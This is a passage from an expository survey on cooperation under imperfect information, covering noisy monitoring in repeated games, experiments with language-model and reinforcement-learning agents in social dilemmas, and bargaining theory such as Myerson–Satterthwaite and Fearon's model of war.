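A better test would use two games with the same prompt, which shows the model only its own payoffs. Suppose option K earns it 71 points if the co-player also chooses K and 12 otherwise, while option L earns 58 if the co-player chooses K and 37 otherwise. In one game, the co-player has the same payoffs, so the game is a stag hunt. In the other, the co-player always earns more from L. Because the model can't tell the games apart at the start, its first choice can depend only on what it assumes about the co-player, and any later difference in its choices between the games must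 come from what it observes.

The black box provides a similar test for a model that isn't told any payoffs. Nax and colleagues gave people the same instructions whether a contributed coin returned 0.4 or 1.6. A model that relies on how public goods games usually go might reduce its contributions in both versions, while a model that learns from its earnings should reduce them when the return is 0.4 and increase them when it is 1.6.

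Filling gaps from memory is a useful skill, and an agent buying a laptop should use whatever it knows about shops. But an agent's success in a famous game is weak evidence of how it will cope when it has nothing relevant to remember. An experimenter could test for reliance on memory by hiding the same information in a famous game and in a newly invented one, and asking the agent before each game to guess what is missing. If it guesses well only in the famous game, and hiding the information changes its behaviour only in the invented one, it was probably relying on memory in the famous game.

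## Seeing others' actions with error or only in aggregate

Players who know every rule and payoff can still disagree about what happened in the last round. Suppose a supplier delivers on time, but the buyer's system records the delivery as late. The buyer's agent must then decide whether to withhold its next payment. Agents that reward cooperation and punish defection need information about past moves, and game theorists distinguish three kinds of monitoring that provide it. Under perfect monitoring, each player sees exactly what the others did. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may be wrong or may give only a total. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal, which may be wrong, and doesn't know what signals the others received.

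### One misread move

Suppose A and B play the first section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both use tit-for-tat. In round two, B misreads A's cooperation as a defection:

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | B thinks A defected |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | B retaliates for round 2 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates for round 3, while B copies A's cooperation |
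| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | B retaliates for round 4, while A copies B's cooperation |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates for round 5, and so on |

Each player now gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Another error can restore mutual cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If each player misreads every move with the same small probability, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and each player averages 2.25 points per round. Rarer errors delay this decline, but the long-run average is the same.

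If A ignores the defection in round three, both players cooperate from round four onwards. A strategy called tit-for-two-tats avoids the feud because it defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Economists call this leniency, and they use forgiveness to mean returning to cooperation after punishing someone. Tit-for-tat forgives as soon as it sees cooperation, but it isn't lenient, so each retaliation provokes another.

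Leniency has a cost. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 4 points and leaves the lenient player with 1.5.

### Price wars without a cheat

Sometimes players have to punish even when they can work out that nobody cheated. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes the standard example, a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. Firms try to keep prices high by limiting output, but each sees only the market price, not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that demand was weak or that a rival secretly sold more.

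Suppose two firms each earn 10 per period while they limit output and 6 during a price war. A firm that cheats earns 14 in that period. The price falls below an agreed trigger 10 per cent of the time if nobody cheats and 60 per cent of the time if one firm does. After a low price, both firms start a price war of fixed length and then return to limited output.

With three-period wars, patient firms have no reason to cheat. They earn about 9.08 per period on average, 3.08 more than during a war, so each three-period war costs a firm about 9.2. Cheating gains a firm 4 but raises the chance of a war by 50 percentage points, which costs it 4.6 on average. With two-period wars, that expected cost would be only 3.3, and cheating would pay.

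The firms therefore spend an average of 3 in every 13 periods in price wars, although neither ever cheats. Because cheating is unprofitable, each firm can infer that weak demand caused the low price. But if they skipped the price war for that reason, cheating would become profitable again. Customers benefit from the lower prices during the wars.

If firms can observe demand, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) predict that price wars will instead occur in booms, when a firm gains more by undercutting a rival. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* cites a simulation in which simple programs that learned the value of each action from past rewards kept prices high under imperfect monitoring, using strategies very similar to those in Green and Porter's model.

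### When each player sees a different signal

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they know when a price war starts and ends. Under private monitoring, each player sees only their own signal of what the other did, so one may start punishing without the other knowing why. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, explain why the usual threat to defect forever after a defection fails in this setting, however accurate the signals are.

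Suppose Alice is certain that Bob will cooperate in the first round, and then receives a signal that he defected. She concludes that the signal was wrong. If she punished him, he would probably see her defection and start punishing her, so she cooperates. But Bob can predict this, so he can defect in the first round without consequences.

Some doubt about Bob can restore the threat. If Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he always defects, and signals are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a bad signal raises that chance to

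0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

Alice now has a reason to respond to the signal, so Bob has a reason to cooperate. As in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, the possibility that a player is a bad or odd type helps ordinary players cooperate.

Jehiel and Samuelson propose another solution, in which players learn from records of earlier games that show actions but not signals. In their small example, players cooperated in five of eight choices before anyone had defected and in one of four afterwards. A player who relies on these averages expects her own defection to make her partner much less cooperative, even though the partner can't see it directly. Her model of the partner is wrong, but it gives her a reason to cooperate.

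### People allow for mistakes

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and a computer sometimes reversed their moves. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Players knew the chance of a reversal but saw only the move that resulted, not the one their partner had chosen. They therefore had to judge whether a defection was deliberate, even though the error changed the move itself rather than the report of it.

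These are the results from the last four games when cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 8:

| Chance of a reversal | Overall cooperation | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players became much more lenient when mistakes were possible. At the lower error rate, they cooperated as often as they did without errors. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was a mistake. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that, at the higher error rate, 20 per cent of players used tit-for-two-tats and 7 per cent used tit-for-tat. It isn't clear why people were more lenient at the lower error rate than at the higher one.

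Leniency also depended on the stakes. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium at the higher error rate, and players cooperated 32 per cent of the time overall. FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, lists one replication of the experiment, which was successful.

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared all three kinds of monitoring while keeping average payoffs the same. The figures below come from the 2015 working paper, in which 206 participants played games that continued with probability 0.9. In the public and private conditions, signals were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public condition, while in the private condition each saw only the signal about their partner.

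| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Cooperation was significantly higher under public than under perfect monitoring. Private monitoring didn't differ significantly from either, despite its theoretical difficulty. Leniency probably explains much of this. If both players in the public condition defected permanently after any bad signal, they would average only 0.37 on a scale where mutual defection is 0 and constant cooperation is 1.

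About a fifth of players in the private condition seemed to keep a running score. They added a point for each signal of cooperation and subtracted one for each signal of defection, within limits of −2 and 2, and cooperated unless the score was negative. This lets a player ignore an occasional bad signal but respond to repeated ones.

People in both experiments had a good chance to learn how far to trust a signal, because Fudenberg and colleagues announced the error rate and Aoyagi and colleagues showed players the true history after each game. An agent in an open setting may get neither the error rate nor the true history.

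### Language models that see only totals

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how language-model agents play when they see a total instead of individual moves. The agents were based on Google's Gemini Pro and played two games.

In the resource-allocation game, agents bid for shares of a resource, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half and gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

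In the Cournot game, each agent chooses a quantity x and earns x(15 − X), where X is the total. With two agents, each chooses 5 in the Nash equilibrium and earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

The pairs came close to the best joint result in both games. In one Cournot game, they lowered their quantities from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds. When the experimenters then forced one agent's quantity up to 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its own to 5. The second agent returned to 3.75 after the experimenters cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5. This shows that an agent can return to cooperating after a concession, but not that it would do so without one.

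Larger groups also learned to cooperate when agents could see each other's individual actions. When agents saw only the sum of those actions, they acted somewhat erratically and didn't approach the efficient result. Yao and colleagues find this irrational, because an agent's payoff depends on the others' actions only through their sum.

That is true within a round, but a total gives less information about how to respond in the next one. With three agents, the best joint quantity is 2.5 each, or 7.5 in total. If the total rises to 8.5, one agent may have added a unit or two may have added half a unit each, so nobody can punish only those responsible. The agents could still punish everyone after a high total, as Green and Porter's firms do, but they would have to settle on a threshold without discussing it.

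Yao and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour with the formula

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σ π̂ⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where πᵢ is the agent's own payoff, π̂ⱼ is its estimate of another agent's payoff, and the sums run over the other agents. The weight θ measures concern for the others' payoffs, and γ measures a preference for similar actions. With γ = 0, two identical agents in the Cournot game would each choose 15/(3 + θ), which gives 5 when θ is 0 and 3.75 when it is 1. The last term requires individual actions, which a total doesn't provide when there are more than two agents.

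The agents also had to guess each other's payoffs, and their written reasoning showed that they usually assumed these matched their own. This assumption works when the agents are similar, but in an open market it could lead an agent to mistake a rival with greater needs for a greedy one. When the true difference in valuations was large, the agents abruptly stopped cooperating and chose whatever was best for themselves.

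Withholding the number of rounds from the agents made their play unstable. They seemed to switch at random between maximising their immediate payoff and planning for later rounds, and the pattern depended heavily on the model.

The prompts limit what we can conclude from the near-efficient results. In the resource game, the prompt explained that all agents would benefit if everyone bid lower, suggested signalling with a low bid, and told the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. With a plainer prompt to maximise total payoff over several rounds, agents changed their actions slowly and the result depended on where they started.

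Yao and colleagues report that other models with long context windows gave similar results, but the experiments mainly used Gemini Pro, and Affonso found large differences in cooperation between models. Yao and colleagues give no figures for the totals-only condition. They describe that condition as also hiding the number of opponents, so the missing individual actions may not explain the whole effect.

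### Corrupted reports in a stag hunt

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested false information more directly, using seven language models. Groups of two, three or five copies of the same model played a stag hunt that succeeded if at least M members chose the stag, with M ranging from one to the whole group. A successful stag hunter got 4 points and an unsuccessful one got 0, while choosing the hare always earned 2. The agents chose in turn, each after seeing the reports of those before it.

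The program secretly reversed the choices of some agents and had the same model write a new justification for each reversed choice. The other agents saw these false reports and didn't know that any agents were corrupted. The program also used the reversed choices to decide whether the hunt succeeded, so the corruption changed the agents' actions as well as what others saw of them.

In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the results were:

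| Corrupted agents | Success based on original choices | Success based on reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall to 12 per cent follows directly from the program's reversals. If all five agents choose the stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains. The smaller fall from 97 to 78 per cent better indicates how agents responded to what they saw, though it isn't a comparison with uncorrupted play, which Liu and colleagues didn't test in groups of five.

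The agents' choices followed the visible reports. Going from no earlier stag reports to all stag reports was associated with a 50-percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the stag. Under a simple rule, the stag is worth choosing if the hunt has at least an even chance of success. In a group of five, this means each of the others must be about 39 per cent likely to join if the hunt needs three hunters, and 84 per cent likely if it needs all five. Applied to the share of stag reports so far, the rule predicted 83 per cent of choices by uncorrupted agents across all the games.

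These are correlations, and earlier disappointing results may have affected later choices too. To isolate the effect of false information, an experimenter would have to change the reports while still carrying out the agents' original choices. The prompt also asked agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether they trusted the others, which may have made them more cooperative or more suspicious than agents with ordinary instructions.

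### What a perfect history leaves untested

A sandbox that shows every agent a perfect history removes a main cause of mistaken conflict, but it also makes very different agents look the same. Two agents using tit-for-tat would cooperate in every round, and so would two using tit-for-two-tats. If the agents occasionally misread each other's moves, the tit-for-tat pair would eventually fall to 2.25 points a round. The tit-for-two-tats pair would lose very little, because a player would have to misread two moves in a row before defecting, and its partner would ignore that one defection.

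Errors matter for language models because many of those Affonso tested are strict reciprocators. Their high cooperation rates with cooperative partners don't show how they would handle an error. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 forgave a single defection only when warned about mistakes.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer histories can erode cooperation, even when they are accurate. It varied the number of past rounds that models could see from 0 to 80, and the effect depended on the model and the game. When models answered without written reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma at every history length, while Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in another dilemma fluctuated between almost 0 and 100 per cent.

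An experimenter could test leniency by reversing one move in sixteen in the history shown to each agent, while leaving the actual moves unchanged. The agents would have to see their points only at the end of the game, because they could otherwise work out the true moves from them. Telling only half of the agents that the record contains errors would show whether the other half allow for mistakes without a warning.

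## Partial observability in learned social dilemmas

The agents in the previous section sometimes misread a co-player's move, but they knew which game they were playing. In a game played on a map, an agent may also fail to see the resource it depends on, the damage other agents do to that resource, or the other agents themselves. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that an agent sees only part of its environment's state. They have studied it mostly with agents that learn by trial and error in small video games.

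### A game seen through a window

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe such games with a model called a partially observable Markov game. It has these parts:

- A state s is everything about the world at one moment, such as the position of every agent and every apple.
- An observation function O gives agent i the observation O(s, i) instead of s itself.
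- Each agent has a set of actions, such as stepping forward or turning left.
- A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions.
- A reward function rᵢ gives agent i's reward for the step.

In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions. The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state that both players see.

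An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as πᵢ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of each action given everything the agent has observed so far. Past observations are useful because an apple tree that has left the agent's view is probably still there. Leibo and colleagues use simpler policies that depend only on the current observation.

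Like the agents that were unsure of the public good's multiplier, these agents learn from their rewards. One common method of reinforcement learning keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of how good action a is after observation o. After each step, it updates the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)].

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available at that point. The agent moves its old estimate a small fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once. In Leibo and colleagues' work, each agent treats the others as part of its environment, so that environment changes as the others learn.

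The designer writes all the rules into the program, but such an agent receives only coloured squares and rewards. Affonso's prompt gives a model the payoff for defection before its first move, whereas a reinforcement learner has to defect to find out. The learner is in much the same position as the people with the black box, except that it may have tens of millions of steps in which to learn. Training reduces its ignorance of the rules but does not widen its limited view of the environment.

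### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

Leibo and colleagues introduced a two-player game called Gathering, in which agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a fixed time. An agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, but nothing behind it. The agents learned to attack more often when apples grew back slowly or when removed rivals stayed out longer.

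Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied two five-player games in which each player sees a 15-by-15 square. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, with a chance per step of 5 per cent when at least three are close by, 2 per cent when there are two, and 0.5 per cent when there is one. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains one point and destroys the patch for everyone.

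In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste collects in a separate river and slows their growth. The game begins with so much waste that no apples grow, so somebody has to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and each agent does better by staying with the apples as long as enough others clean.

Agents in both games can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The beam has to hit its target, which is difficult if the free-rider is out of sight. An agent at the river in Cleanup may see neither the apples nor the agents eating them. It could walk to the field, but it would then have to judge from its current view which agents had cleaned earlier. In Harvest, an agent that returns to an empty patch cannot see who emptied it.

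Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then gave some agents a dislike of unequal rewards:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

The sums run over the other agents, and e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable, because it fined the others for taking too much. The fines used up a large part of the group's gains. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, but in groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly.

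Hughes and colleagues say punishment failed in Cleanup because a fine for staying in the field doesn't make cleaning any more attractive. This explanation doesn't depend on the offenders being out of sight. They also let every agent observe everyone's running total, regardless of location, so an envious agent knew that somebody was getting ahead even if it couldn't see where. Because agents had more information than the window alone would provide, these results probably understate how hard it is to punish free-riding that happens out of sight.

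Agents can sustain a harvest without learning restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of Harvest in which a beam temporarily removes the agent it hits. Agents first stripped the field, then learned to shoot each other, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were left to eat them. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the payoffs in a similar two-player game. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both held back. An agent that kept stunning a peaceful rival earned about 0.9 while the rival earned slightly less than zero, so the pair's total was higher than when both held back.

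### How not knowing the game can help

*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2022) isolates partial observability in a much smaller game. In each round, two agents face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability. Each agent gets a signal of which game it is, and the signal is wrong with probability ν. At ν = 0 the agents always know the game, and at ν = 0.5 the signal carries no information.

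Barfuss and Mann derived equations for how agents learn from signals of the state that can be wrong. The equations assume unlimited experience between updates, which removes the effect of luck. The agents treat each signal as the true state and don't calculate how likely it is to be wrong, but the rewards they average after each signal already reflect its errors.

These payoffs are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Mutual cooperation is worth 5 and mutual defection 0 in both games, in line with the averages in the paper. A player who cooperates alone gets −2 in both games, while one who defects alone gets 7 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the stag hunt.

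If both agents know the game, they can cooperate in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, so they average 2.5 points. With a little noise (ν = 0.25), agents that still follow their signals sometimes defect in a stag hunt by mistake, and their average falls to about 1.9.

With more noise, a better outcome becomes possible. Suppose an agent sees the signal for a prisoner's dilemma, and its partner always cooperates. Defecting then earns

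7(1 − ν) + 1ν = 7 − 6ν

on average, while cooperating earns 5. Once ν is above one third, cooperating is better. Both agents can then cooperate whatever signal they see, and each gets 5 points every round. The agents can no longer pick out the rounds in which defection pays, and across the rounds they can't tell apart it costs more than it gains.

Barfuss and Mann's learning agents followed this pattern. Their average reward first fell as noise increased, but above a critical noise level, they could settle on full cooperation. Constant defection also remained stable, so the result depended on where they started. Economists already knew that such equilibria exist, and the new finding was that simple learners can reach them.

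The benefit disappears when only one agent is uninformed. With the same invented payoffs, suppose one agent always knows the game and the other never does. The informed agent defects in every prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in every stag hunt, averaging 6. The uninformed agent averages 1.5 if it always cooperates and 0.5 if it always defects, so it cooperates and the other exploits it. Barfuss and Mann found this inequality in their simulations too. Shared ignorance is also unstable, because each agent gains by finding out which game it is in. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an authority might have to control information to keep everyone equally uninformed.

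The result also depends on the payoffs. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, two agents that know which game they are playing can average 2.5 points, with 4 from hunting the stag together and 1 from mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If neither can tell the games apart, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 on average, while cooperating earns 3.5. Both then defect in every round, including in the stag hunt, and average 1.5.

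Partial observability can also trap a learner in almost the worst possible result. Barfuss and Mann found this in a single-agent task, so a co-player's choices did not cause it. The agent is on either the left or the right. It earns 1 for switching sides and −1 for staying, but its signal of which side it is on may be useless.

If the agent explores little, it might choose Left almost every time. It stays on the left, loses a point at each step, and learns that Left is bad. It then switches to Right, earns a single point for crossing, and gets stuck on the right. The one good reward has no influence because the model averages it with an unlimited number of bad ones. The agent repeats this cycle forever, earning about −1 per step. An agent that explores more learns to choose at random and averages 0.

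An agent that remembers its last action avoids the problem by learning, within two updates, to alternate between Left and Right. It then earns a reward of 1 at every step without any useful signal. The cycle is therefore a failure of agents without memory, and assuming unlimited experience makes it more severe than it would be in practice.

### Agents that share one network

Agents can see every relevant move and still not know how the others are learning. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All 900 chose their actions using the same neural network, which learned from everyone's experience. Designers often share a network because it speeds up training for large groups.

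Each agent observed only its own last move and those of its four neighbours. It did not observe how far training had progressed or how randomly the agents were acting. Four cooperating neighbours might be part of a stable group at one stage of training and be cooperating briefly by chance at another, but the network received the same five numbers in both cases.

Weng and Lee controlled random exploration with a setting called temperature, which starts high and falls during training. After training, they switched learning off and measured cooperation with the same small amount of randomness in every condition. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration during training increased, and it fell further when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. The network's estimates still stabilised, but its values for cooperating and defecting became almost equal.

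They then added the missing information to what the agents observed and left the game and learning method unchanged:

| Added to the observation | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Current temperature | Slightly higher at low and medium exploration, lower than without it at high exploration |
| Progress of training | Much higher in a narrow middle range, then a sharp fall |
| Both | Stable, and slightly higher as exploration increases |

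Weng and Lee take this as causal evidence that partial observability makes the collapse worse, though not that it is the only cause. The experiment shows that the added inputs matter, since nothing else changed, but it is less clear that the missing information was the problem. The temperature falls linearly throughout training, so within one run the network could work out most of the information in both signals, temperature and training progress, from either one. The large benefit of combining them may therefore come partly from presenting the same information in a form that the network can use more easily.

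Weng and Lee also tested the effect of sharing by dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation in these groups partly recovered at high exploration, which supports their view that sharing contributes to the collapse. However, the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee set the threshold for a collapse at 15 per cent cooperation for the groups and 55 per cent for the single network, so only the shapes of the two trends can be compared.

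### How much current test suites let agents see

Most studies use a fixed observation window. Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent games, tests how trained agents cope with unfamiliar co-players. Madhushani and colleagues used its games unmodified and varied how much agents valued each other's rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) built its own versions of two games on Melting Pot and gave agents a limited view in one and a complete view in the other. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Melting Pot games to run much faster and gave agents the same window in all nine environments. Its experiments vary the rewards and learning methods.

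*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) comes closest to varying how much agents observe while keeping the game fixed. It uses full and partial views of two games, which allows a direct comparison as long as the training settings also stay the same.

| Source | Game | Squares an agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | Harvest with 12 agents | 7 × 7 |
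| *Fairness over Equality* | Harvest | 11 × 11 |
| *Fairness over Equality* | Coins | The whole grid |
| Guo and colleagues | All nine games | 11 × 11 |
| Hughes and colleagues | Harvest and Cleanup | 15 × 15 |
| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* | Clean Up | 47 × 47 (everything) or 15 × 15 |
| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* | Commons Harvest | 73 × 73 (everything) or 15 × 15 |

An agent with a 7 × 7 observation window sees less than a quarter of the area visible through a 15 × 15 one, so two studies of "Harvest" can give their agents very different information. The studies often differ in map, group size and punishment too, so readers can infer little about the effect of the window from a difference in cooperation rates.

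### Learning, monitoring and incentives

Even a comparison that varied only the size of the observation window would need careful interpretation, because a smaller window can have effects that work against each other. It can make the game harder to learn, make it harder to see who defected, or change which action is best given what an agent knows.

Making a game harder to learn can reduce or increase cooperation, depending on whether cooperating or defecting is the harder skill. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative, because hunting together is the harder skill. By the same reasoning, a narrow observation window in Gathering might produce agents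 that are peaceful only because they never learned to aim.

One way to detect this is to train a single agent alone with each window. If it collects fewer apples with the smaller window, at least part of any difference in group play comes from the difficulty of finding and managing apples. This test wouldn't detect difficulties that arise only with other agents, such as learning to aim.

Another method gives the learning algorithm every agent's observations during training, while each agent still acts on its own view. Guo and colleagues found that an algorithm of this kind did well in Clean Up, but its training was less stable, and in two other games it did worse than agents that learned from their own views and shared a common reward.

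To isolate monitoring, an experimenter could hide distant agents but leave all apples and waste visible. The agents would then know the state of the resource but not who was responsible for it. Hughes and colleagues instead delayed the penalty that an envious agent receives when others get ahead, and effective punishment in Harvest disappeared. Their experiment didn't test monitoring, because the agents could see as much as before, but the delay made it harder to learn whom to punish.

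Barfuss and Mann's game shows most clearly how partial observability affects incentives. The payoffs in its two possible games stay the same, but an agent that can't tell the games apart has to choose one action for both, and the best choice can change from defection to cooperation. Changing the rewards themselves is a different intervention, and it can have a very large effect even when the observation window stays fixed. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up, agents that valued only their own apples received practically no return, but when they valued a co-player's apple half as much as their own, the average return rose to 1,780.

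An experimenter can check whether a smaller observation window changes agents' incentives by training some agents to cooperate and others to defect, separately for each window size. Hughes and colleagues did this with one window size, plotting what an additional cooperator or defector earns against the number of other cooperators. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up, at least three agents must clean before apples grow, and a defector then earns more than a cooperator. If the cooperator and defector curves looked the same with a smaller window but freely learning agents cooperated less, the cause would more likely be harder learning or weaker monitoring than a change in incentives.

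## Private values and disclosure in bargaining and markets

Two agents can read every message in a negotiation and still not know each other's limits. In the earlier laptop example, the buyer's agent's best offer was 450 dollars, although half the shops would not accept less than 550. When that offer fails, any price between 550 and the buyer's value of 600 would have suited both sides. The offer was still the right choice because the chance of a larger gain justified the risk of losing a small one.

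This deal would go through if a platform's rules fixed the price at 575 dollars, because every shop would sell and the buyer would still gain 25. A fixed price works here because the buyer's value is above every shop's reservation value. When the two sides' possible values overlap, there may be no rules under which every worthwhile deal goes through.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. The seller's cost c is the least she would accept, and the buyer's value v is the most he would pay. The theorem has five conditions:

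- Each side knows its own number and treats the other's as an independent random draw, which can fall anywhere within a known range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if, knowing its own number, it expects to lose on average.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the buyer and seller trade whenever v is above c and never when v is below c.

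The theorem covers every procedure, including long exchanges of messages. Myerson and Satterthwaite could prove this because a mediator can replace any procedure by asking both sides for their private values and then carrying out what they would have done under the original rules. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, its original strategy would not have been its best one. They therefore only had to study procedures in which both sides report honestly.

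However, the mediator must pay a subsidy to get honest reports and complete every worthwhile deal. Suppose it approves every deal in which the reported value is above the reported cost, charges the buyer the seller's reported cost, and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, so both tell the truth and every worthwhile deal happens. But each side receives the whole gain, v − c, so the mediator has to contribute v − c to each deal. If value and cost are both uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

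Whether private values prevent worthwhile deals depends on the possible costs and values and on who owns what at the start. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile deal. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* shows that partners with private values can always arrange for the one who values the business most to buy the others out, provided that none of them starts with too large a share.

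### Values and costs between 0 and 1

Chatterjee and Samuelson, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple rule in which both sides submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade. When v and c are both uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

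The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. The buyer would have got this deal by honestly bidding 0.6, but that would also raise the price in deals he would have made anyway, and his average gain would fall from about 0.061 to 0.046.

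The lost gains follow from a short calculation:

1. A deal is worthwhile half the time, and the average gap between v and c is then 1/3. The possible gains are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per negotiation.
2. The gap is at least 1/4 in 9/32 of negotiations, and it then averages 1/2. The realised gains are 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64.
3. The share realised is 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32, or about 84 per cent.

Only 9 in 16 worthwhile deals happen, but the missed ones are those with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average in this case. A broker who maximises its own profit does worse. It allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which realises half of the possible gains. This matters for any platform that takes a cut of its agents' deals.

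People seem to bargain much like this when offers are sealed. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports that individual bids and asks over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

### War as a failed bargain

Unlike a failed sale, a failed negotiation between states can leave both sides much worse off than when they started. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is costly and risky, a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting exists under very broad conditions. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires showing why they fail to reach such a settlement.

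Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If the challenger has an 80 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 70 to the challenger and 10 to the defender on average. Any settlement that gives the challenger between 70 and 90 is better for both. But the defender doesn't know the challenger's chance of winning and thinks 50 per cent is as likely as 80. At 50 per cent, war would be worth only 40 to the challenger.

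If the defender can make only one offer, offering 70 guarantees peace and leaves it with 30. Offering 40 leaves it with 60 if the challenger is weak, but leads to war and leaves it with 10 if the challenger is strong. Both types are equally likely, so offering 40 gives the defender an average of 35. It therefore offers 40 and accepts an even chance of war. A strong challenger would like to reveal its strength, but a weak one could gain 30 by claiming to be strong, so the defender has no reason to believe the claim from either. Fearon's first explanation of war is this combination of private information about capabilities or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

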